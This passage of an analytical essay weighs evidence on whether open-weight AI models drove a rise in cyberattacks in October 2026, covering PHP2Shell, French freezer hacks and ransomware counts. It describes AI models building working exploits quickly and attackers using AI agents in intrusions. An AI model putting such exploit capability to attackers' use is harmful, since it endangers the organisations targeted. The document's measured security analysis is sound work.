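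The AI researcher Nathan Lambert used the same timing to argue against a step change. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that an open Mythos in April would have brought something "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it (Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). His first test came too soon, because attackers need time to adopt a model and victims need time to report attacks. A quiet first month is about what one would expect whether or not a surge was coming.

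### How defence changes the timing

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so attacks might not rise after a jump in capability. Anthropic expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run but says that attackers could have the advantage at first. It restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners to give defenders a head start. The release of the GLM-5.3 weights limited that head start to less than five months.

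The risk from each flaw depends on whether the owners of affected systems install the patch before attackers have a working exploit. AI can shorten the time attackers need to build one. Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in the Chrome browser and another known flaw. According to Kumari, it built an exploit that combined them in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a person's attention. This is one success in a laboratory, so we can't infer from it how quickly attackers typically exploit new flaws. Exploits built quickly also often fail, like the hundreds of useless ones that followed the PHP patches in October.

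AI can also speed up patching, but more at some stages than others. A model may write a fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to test it and find a time to restart its systems. Some organisations can't patch at all, for instance because the maker of an old machine no longer supplies updates.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run a program with a newly published flaw, and 100 of them can't patch it. Among the other 900, the number still exposed halves every ten days at ordinary speed, or every two days with AI's help.

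| Time until a working exploit exists | Still exposed, ordinary patching | Still exposed, faster patching |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 325 | 101 |
| 5 days | 736 | 259 |
| 1 day | 940 | 736 |

If attackers speed up from 20 days to one while patching becomes five times as fast, the number of exposed organisations still rises from 325 to 736. If only the defenders speed up, it falls to 101, nearly all of which can't patch. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI is finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also note that most successful intrusions still result from basic failings, such as default passwords, which faster patching doesn't fix.

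Finding more flaws can raise attacks at first and lower them later. As long as a flaw stays hidden, only attackers who discover it themselves can use it. Once a public patch gives it away, everyone who hasn't installed the patch is at risk. As more owners patch, the flaw becomes nearly worthless. Here is an invented batch of 50 flaws:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Each later month | Total after 7 months |
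|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks if the flaws stay hidden | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 350 |
| Attacks if the makers publish patches | 200 | 100 | 25 | 5 | 345 |

Publishing a batch of flaws quadruples attacks in the first month, but by the seventh month it has prevented more attacks than it caused. On a chart this would look like a temporary spike. But if defenders publish a new batch every month, the spikes overlap and attacks stay high until the supply of old flaws runs down. That could take years if new software brings new flaws just as fast.

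AI could raise the number of attacks even if no attacker used it. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview published about 40% more flaws relative to other large non-Chinese firms, according to a post that Mediafax reproduces. An attacker with ordinary tools could have exploited some of those flaws on machines whose owners were slow to patch. Someone testing whether AI caused a rise should say whether they count such attacks, because the remedy for them is faster patching, not tighter control of models.

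### Sharper tests

A better test would predict which attacks should rise, and when, as well as whether the total should. Different kinds of help became available without effective restrictions at different times:

| Kind of help | Earliest good evidence of open access | What should follow if attackers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising flaws in code | April, when small open models spotted flaws that Anthropic had showcased | More attacks on little-known flaws from late spring |
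| Taking over a weakly defended network | Late July, with Kimi K3, but unreliably | Faster spread inside victims' networks from late summer |
| Developing browser exploits | About 28 August, with GLM-5.3 | More and quicker exploits for browser flaws from autumn |
| Avoiding detection | None; even GPT-6 Astra hardly improved on its predecessor | No change in how often intruders go unnoticed |

The April date is the least certain. According to The Decoder, all eight models that the startup AISLE tried caught one of the showcased bugs, but AISLE had shown them the relevant code. If attacks rose in this order, the pattern would be much harder to attribute to coincidence than a single bad month. If they all rose in the same fortnight, the cause was probably something else, such as the release of a scaffold or a change in how victims report attacks.

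AI should also help weak attackers more than elite ones, at least where it supplies skills that elite attackers already had. Investigators should sort attackers by what they did before the model came out, because a novice with a good agent may now look like an expert. New groups with no record need a separate category. Suppose intrusions by groups with a long record of advanced attacks rise from 50 to 55 a month, while those by groups that had only ever used simple tools rise from 50 to 100. Better detection would be unlikely to explain that pattern, unless it had improved mainly for simple attacks.

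Attacks that AI does little to help are a useful comparison. Good examples are laptop theft and misuse of data by employees with legitimate access, since neither requires breaking into a computer system. Suppose reports of these rise by 20% over the same months in which reports of software exploitation rise by 80%. If whatever caused the 20% rise affected both groups equally, exploitation rose by a further 50%, because 1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5. If both had risen by 80%, the most likely explanation would be that worried organisations were looking harder and reporting more.

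Researchers can repeat these tests with each new open-weight release. GLM-5.2 came out in June, Kimi K3 was due by the end of July, and GLM-5.3 followed about a month later. If a lack of exploit skill was limiting attackers, attacks should rise much more after GLM-5.3 than after either of the other releases. The releases are so close together that delayed effects of one could look like immediate effects of the next, so researchers would need to know which model the attackers used.

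## Applying the tests to October 2026

Security practitioners were calling the month "Black October" before it was over, because several serious software flaws and break-ins had become public within days of each other. Better evidence of the number of attacks came later, from a Reuters survey of 16 firms published in late November and a count of ransomware victims that now runs to the end of that month.

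### What the firms counted

Many of the firms put the October rise at between 30% and 100%, according to The Business Times, though they did not all count the same thing.

| Firm | What it counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuidePoint Security | Calls for response teams from regular customers | Not stated | Fivefold increase |
| Sygnia | Cyberattacks | October 2025 | Tripled |
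| Wiz | Requests to investigate suspected breaches | Not stated | Threefold increase |
| Cisco | Incidents | Its 2026 average | More than doubled |
| Kroll | Responders' workload | October 2025 | +72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire and Veeam | Incidents or critical cases | October 2025 or a comparable period | About +67% |
| LevelBlue | Responders' workload | October 2025 | +60% |
| Rapid7 | Incidents | October 2025 | +41% |
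| Booz Allen Hamilton | Responders' workload | October 2025 | +27% |
| Sophos | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat, but billable hours +23% |
| Huntress | Incidents | October 2025 | Flat |
| SentinelOne | Incidents and requests | Every earlier month | A record, without a figure |

Most of these firms compared October with the same month a year earlier, so their figures don't show whether incidents jumped suddenly or grew steadily. Cisco's figure is more useful because it compares October with the 2026 average. Steady growth since January would have had to be about 17–20% a month for October to reach twice that average (17% if Cisco left October out of the average). Growth that fast is unlikely, so Cisco's incidents probably rose sharply at some point late in the year.

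The flat counts at Sophos and Huntress show that the rise was uneven. Perhaps attackers were less interested in the two firms' customers, or the firms stopped more intrusions before they became incidents.

Christiaan Beek, a vice-president at Rapid7, said that lower-level intrusions were spiking but the number of severe incidents had stayed level. Suppose Rapid7 had 100 incidents in October 2025, of which 20 were severe. If the total rose 41% while severe incidents stayed at 20, lesser incidents would increase by about half, from 80 to 121, and the severe share would fall from 20% to 14%.

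### Why the figures can't be pooled

A call may be a false alarm, a case is a call that a firm has accepted, and a breach is a confirmed intrusion. Billable hours measure work, so they can rise even when the number of victims doesn't. Sophos's staff billed 23% more hours for the same number of incidents, possibly because intrusions had become harder to clean up or because nervous customers wanted extra checks. Averaging GuidePoint's calls with Sophos's incidents would not give a useful number, because they measure different things.

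The comparison gets worse when firms turn victims away, because a rejected victim usually calls another firm. In this invented example, three firms each had 40 cases in September, and the number of victims then rose by half.

| Firm | Victims who called it first in October | Most cases it could take | Cases in October | Change from September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 45 | 45 | +13% |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 | +25% |
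| C | 60 | 100 | 85 | +113% |
| All three | 180 | 195 | 180 | +50% |

Firm C's cases more than doubled because it took the 25 victims the other firms had rejected. The three firms received 205 calls from 180 victims, a 71% rise in calls. A journalist would greatly overestimate the surge by interviewing only Firm C, and would nearly miss it by interviewing only Firm A.

Sygnia's chief executive said that on 29 October his company turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. This is good evidence that Sygnia had no spare capacity, but weak evidence about the number of attacks, because the company may have turned away only a handful of victims in the first half of the year.

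### PHP2Shell and the early leak

The best-known flaws of the month were in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Two of them, CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619, are known as PHP2Shell. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains the mistake behind them. When PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its clean-up routine, even if it has only half built a piece of data. The routine then treats that data as complete. An attacker who sends a request that fails at exactly the right moment can use this to run commands on the server.

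Defenders used AI to find a way to exploit the flaws. The security company Calif used OpenAI models, and Google's Wiz used its own AI agent with models from Google and OpenAI. But a person at Calif chose where to look, starting from a similar bug first found in 2004, according to a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). PHP's maintainers had also known about the underlying problem since 2024 but hadn't considered it urgent. The discovery is evidence that AI can turn a long-suspected flaw into a working attack, but not that it found the flaw without prior leads.

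The maintainers planned to release the patch on 22 October. Tom's Hardware describes a small team with one full-time employee, and it lost control of the schedule. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) combines the PHP Foundation's account with the company's own records of web traffic:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
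| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first request from a tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software company Chainguard publishes a version with the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |

The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard for releasing the fix early, which gave attackers a chance to study it before other users could install it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The early release can't have prompted the first tools, though, because Fastly saw them almost four hours before it. Amazon recorded an attempt against one of its honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) on 17 October, three days before the leak. Nobody has established how that attacker knew about the flaw.

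### Attempts and break-ins

Cloudflare's chief executive told Hindustan Times that the company, which handles traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

Many of these requests may not have come from attackers. Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools named after PHP2Shell, and about a third contained text describing them as defensive, for example as an authorised check. Attackers can include the same text and defenders can leave it out, so the true share of defensive requests is uncertain. Check Point saw attempts against one in ten organisations worldwide, but ETN's *PHP-hyökkäykset leviävät* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean any of the attempts succeeded.

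Very few attackers are known to have succeeded. On 25 October, Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used PHP2Shell against a European government agency, because it couldn't confirm how they had got in. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on his own honeypots. He had set them up to favour the attacker, so the attacks prove that the exploit works, but not that it works on ordinary servers.

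One obstacle for attackers was a standard protection that changes where a program sits in memory each time it runs, so they have to guess its location. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security said that many of the public exploits were "vibe coded", meaning that people had let an AI model write them with little checking, and that most didn't work reliably on real systems (TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026)). If he is right, AI may have added many attempts but hardly any break-ins.

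In the largest confirmed case, the security company Dream found that a group had scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that looked vulnerable, and broken into 24 of them, plus a management server. The group got into one in ten of the firewalls it selected, so the flaws were dangerous when attackers chose their targets well, even though 25 break-ins is a tiny number compared with Cloudflare's millions of attempts. In one network linked to the US government, the attackers also stole a password and a list of users.

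Dream also found Claude Code and other AI tools in the attackers' environment. *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* (Tom's Guide, 2026) says the tools' exact role is unclear, so we can't tell whether the group needed AI.

More break-ins may still come to light. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reported that 32.5 million PHP services showed a vulnerable version number a week after the announcement. Some were probably safe, since suppliers often fix a program without changing its version number. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro still reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins.

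### How much of the month PHP2Shell explains

PHP2Shell can't explain much of what happened before 21 October, so any surge it caused would have to fall mostly in the last 11 days of the month. If a firm had 60% more incidents than normal in October as a whole, and the first 20 days were normal, the last 11 days must have averaged about 2.7 times the normal rate. If its incidents tripled, those days must have averaged 6.6 times the normal rate. With so few confirmed PHP2Shell break-ins, the flaws are very unlikely to have caused a surge of that size in real intrusions.

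The PHP2Shell flaws could have caused a surge in calls, because a company that reads about them and finds strange requests in its records may ask for an investigation even if nobody got in. PHP2Shell is therefore more likely to have inflated GuidePoint's and Wiz's figures than the others. Daily counts would settle this, because calls about PHP2Shell should jump on 21 October and mostly turn out to be false alarms.

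Several serious incidents also came too early or used other methods. Excélsior's *Octubre dispara 23% los ciberataques de ransomware* (2026) lists one that Denmark announced on 5 October, in which intruders used a private company's valid login to search 8.8 million records in the national population register. Two days later, ransomware at the Japanese cloud provider IDC Frontier affected 495 companies and local governments, which gave those incidents a separate shared cause. According to The Standard (2026), investigators had found no common attacker behind the data thefts and losses at the end of the month, and no verified link to PHP2Shell.

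PHP2Shell probably contributed more to October's reputation than to its break-ins. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, traces the name "Black October" to a few days when PHP2Shell coincided with weak security certificates, a hacked AI software package and a severe flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers. Three of the four, including PHP2Shell, were flaws that defenders had reported. An online discussion that helped spread the name also included a compromise of backup software that took place between April and July (The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026)). Such a list shows what became public in October rather than which attacks happened that month.

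### The supermarket freezers

On the night of 11 October, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigeration systems across France. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reports that they targeted 700 commercial sites, mostly supermarkets, and that at least 15 fires broke out. One supermarket owner estimated the total cost at up to tens of millions of euros. The firms might count this single campaign as 700 incidents.

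The hackers didn't need advanced methods. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates, and that it had long advised supermarkets to replace it (Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026)). Kevin Tellier, an engineer at the security company Synacktiv, said that "a 15-year-old kid could have done this". His company had reported similar flaws to Danfoss three years earlier, according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*.

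On 9 November, France blamed the attack on Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. French officials cited the servers used, the attack's resemblance to the unit's earlier work and traces of Farsi. Prosecutors added that some of the internet addresses led back to devices in Iran (ITPro's *France blames Iran for fridge attacks*). The traces of Farsi would be easy to fake. The other evidence is harder to dismiss, but outsiders can't check it. Iran denies any role.

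If France is right about who the attackers were, they had carried out similar hacks before. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) says the same unit hacked industrial controllers in several US states in 2023 and 2024, before the AI models of 2026.

Many people speculated that AI had helped, but nobody publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that it could have by using AI to build working exploits for the same refrigeration systems in 28 minutes, for about $6 (Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”*). Their test shows that people with much less skill than a military hacking unit could now carry out the attack, but it doesn't show how this unit did it.

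The equipment had been vulnerable for years, which made the attack possible but doesn't explain why it happened in October 2026. One possible reason is that the war with the United States and Israel, under way since February, gave Iran a motive. Another is that AI had made such attacks cheaper. A second wave in November hit more than 100 establishments in other European countries, as well as refrigerators at French blood banks. If investigators trace that wave to the same unit, motive becomes the better explanation. If they find that several unconnected amateurs were responsible, Claroty's $6 exploit becomes much more relevant.

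### Ransomware before and after October

Ransomware leak sites provide the best monthly series, and the only one here that continues into November. These are the numbers of victims that criminals claimed:

| Tracker | July | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCC Group | 973 | 1,073 | 851 | 1,049 | – |
| Check Point | 964 | 1,042 | 824 | – | – |
| ZeroFox | – | – | 690 | 852 | – |
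| Comparitech | – | – | 823 | 1,040 | 1,122 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026) reports a 23% rise from September in NCC Group's count of victims, and Excélsior found similar rises in ZeroFox's and Comparitech's counts. The agreement isn't surprising, because all three companies read much the same leak sites. More importantly, September's count was unusually low. NCC Group had counted even more victims in August than in October (Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Reach Record High for 2026* (2026)), so most of the 23% rise was a recovery from September's drop. NCC Group's October count was only about 9% above its average for July to September. ZeroFox's was 7% above its average for those months, and Comparitech's was 19% above.

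We can also compare October with the earlier trend. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) gives Comparitech's total for July to September as 2,627, which was 27% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year before. Here is what each growth rate would predict from the monthly average of 876:

| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at the latest quarterly rate (8.3% a month) | 1,027 | 1,112 |
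| Growth continues at the yearly rate (4.0% a month) | 948 | 986 |
| Claims that Comparitech counted | 1,040 | 1,122 |

Claims in October and November were not unusual compared with the faster trend. They were 10% above the slower trend in October and 14% above it in November, but they had been 10% below it in September, so differences of this size are not remarkable. If ransomware did speed up, it did so by the summer.

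The climb began even earlier. The security company Black Kite dates a sustained rise to the six months from October 2025, a period that began half a year before Claude Mythos Preview (Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026)). Another company, ReliaQuest, found 50% more leak-site victims in the last quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before (Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Victim Numbers Rise, Despite Drop in Active Extortion Groups*). Two busy autumns might suggest a seasonal pattern but are too few to establish one.

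A fall in ransom payments would also raise these counts. One company estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, and another says that fewer than one in four do now (Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026)). If the share fell from 28% to 24%, the number of victims who refused would rise by only about 6%, so the fall in payments can't explain most of the climb.

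The claims themselves are unreliable. Victims had confirmed only 74 of November's 1,122 claims by the start of December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026). Many of the others are probably real, since companies have reasons to keep quiet. But in July one group published a batch of what seem to be older cases, and such batches can distort a month's count. The first day or so of December brought more than 120 claims, over half of them from two groups, which doesn't indicate how many the rest of the month will bring.

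One new group may also account for much of October's increase. N0n, which first appeared in September, claimed 133 victims in October, while NCC Group's total rose by 198. Rebecca Moody of Comparitech attributes N0n's rapid start to AI, but she cites no evidence from its attacks. NCC Group also blames AI for October's rise, but it warns that new groups may be experienced criminals using a new name.

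### Weighing the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers with AI | Many more simple attacks on unrelated victims, with traces of agents | Simple intrusions rose at Rapid7, and investigators found agents in some large campaigns |
| Shared vulnerabilities | A rise after 21 October, mostly through PHP | Millions of attempts but few confirmed break-ins |
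| State campaigns | A few damaging attacks that suit a government's aims | Fits the freezers, and probably the Binance theft |
| Better detection and reporting | Calls rise more than confirmed breaches, and leak sites stay level | Two of the largest increases were in calls and requests, but leak sites grew too |
| Press attention | More calls after the headlines, and more old cases in the news | Both probably happened |
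| A year-long climb | Growth before October and no break | Fits ransomware and Rapid7, but fits Cisco poorly |

These explanations can all be partly true, and some are hard to separate. For example, an attacker who uses an AI agent to exploit a shared flaw belongs in two rows.

Criminals post their claims on leak sites whether or not a victim is paying attention, so the sites help to rule out the idea that victims merely became more alert. But ransomware can't account for all of the responders' extra work. ZeroFox's October count was about 22% above its monthly average for late 2025, and most of the firms that reported a rise reported a larger one. The rest must have come from other kinds of intrusion, from victims who would not have asked for help a year ago, or from customers whom other firms had turned away. Rapid7's rise in lesser intrusions suggests that other kinds of intrusion played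 a part.

Attackers with AI agents would produce that kind of rise, and there is direct evidence that they were active. On 19 October, Reuters reported that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. Two days later, Microsoft said that a hacker was using ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. A few such campaigns could keep many responders busy. This explanation also requires that the free attack tools and the open-weight models became available shortly before the rise, and they did.

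However, none of the firms in Reuters' survey reported how many of its cases contained traces of an agent, either in October or a year earlier. The firms see many attacks, so their view that AI drove the surge is informed, but it is still a bare assertion. They also have a financial interest in that view because they sell protection against such attacks. Sundararajan raises a similar concern about AI companies, which could profit from selling defences against a danger that their own products increase.

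A cheaper supply of stolen access might have had the same effect. Criminals called access brokers break into companies and sell the access to others. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware access brokers are moving their deals off public forums* (2026), the average price of basic access fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to below $500 by the third quarter of 2026. Lower prices let more groups attack more companies, whether or not they use AI. But the brokers may be using AI to break in more cheaply, in which case this explanation is the same as the first.

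State campaigns explain some of the most damaging events, but not the hundreds of ransomware claims by dozens of groups. Richard Horne of the NCSC gives a simpler account of the general danger in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, where he argues that AI lets attackers exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. The freezers show that such weaknesses existed, and Rapid7's figures are what we would expect if attackers had begun to exploit them on that scale.

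### A verdict on each claim

October 2026 very probably had more incidents than October 2025. Too many firms reported a rise for chance or a single flaw to explain it, even allowing for victims who called several firms. It is less certain that October differed sharply from the rest of 2026. Cisco's count and the doubling since May that Marsh reported suggest that it did, but the ransomware series looks more like fast growth that began earlier.

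The evidence doesn't establish that incidents in general became more severe. Rapid7 saw no increase in severe incidents. Sophos's longer hours and the rise in critical cases that some firms reported suggest greater severity, but each firm decides for itself what is critical. Total losses were exceptional, but mainly because of the Binance theft.

AI probably contributed to the rise in simple intrusions. Investigators have found AI agents in real campaigns, and the pattern at Rapid7 is consistent with AI having contributed. But nobody has shown that AI caused most of the increase, and it clearly wasn't necessary for some of the month's most dramatic attacks. The longer rise in ransomware began before the spring 2026 models existed, so they can't have started it, though they may have sustained it.

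Ransomware claims rose again in November, so October was not a one-month spike in that series, though it could still be part of an existing trend. The response firms have not published comparable counts for November, and even a 50% level shift would normally take until the end of December to distinguish from a spike. A lasting increase in attacks is more likely than not, but a lasting step up in October is not yet proven.
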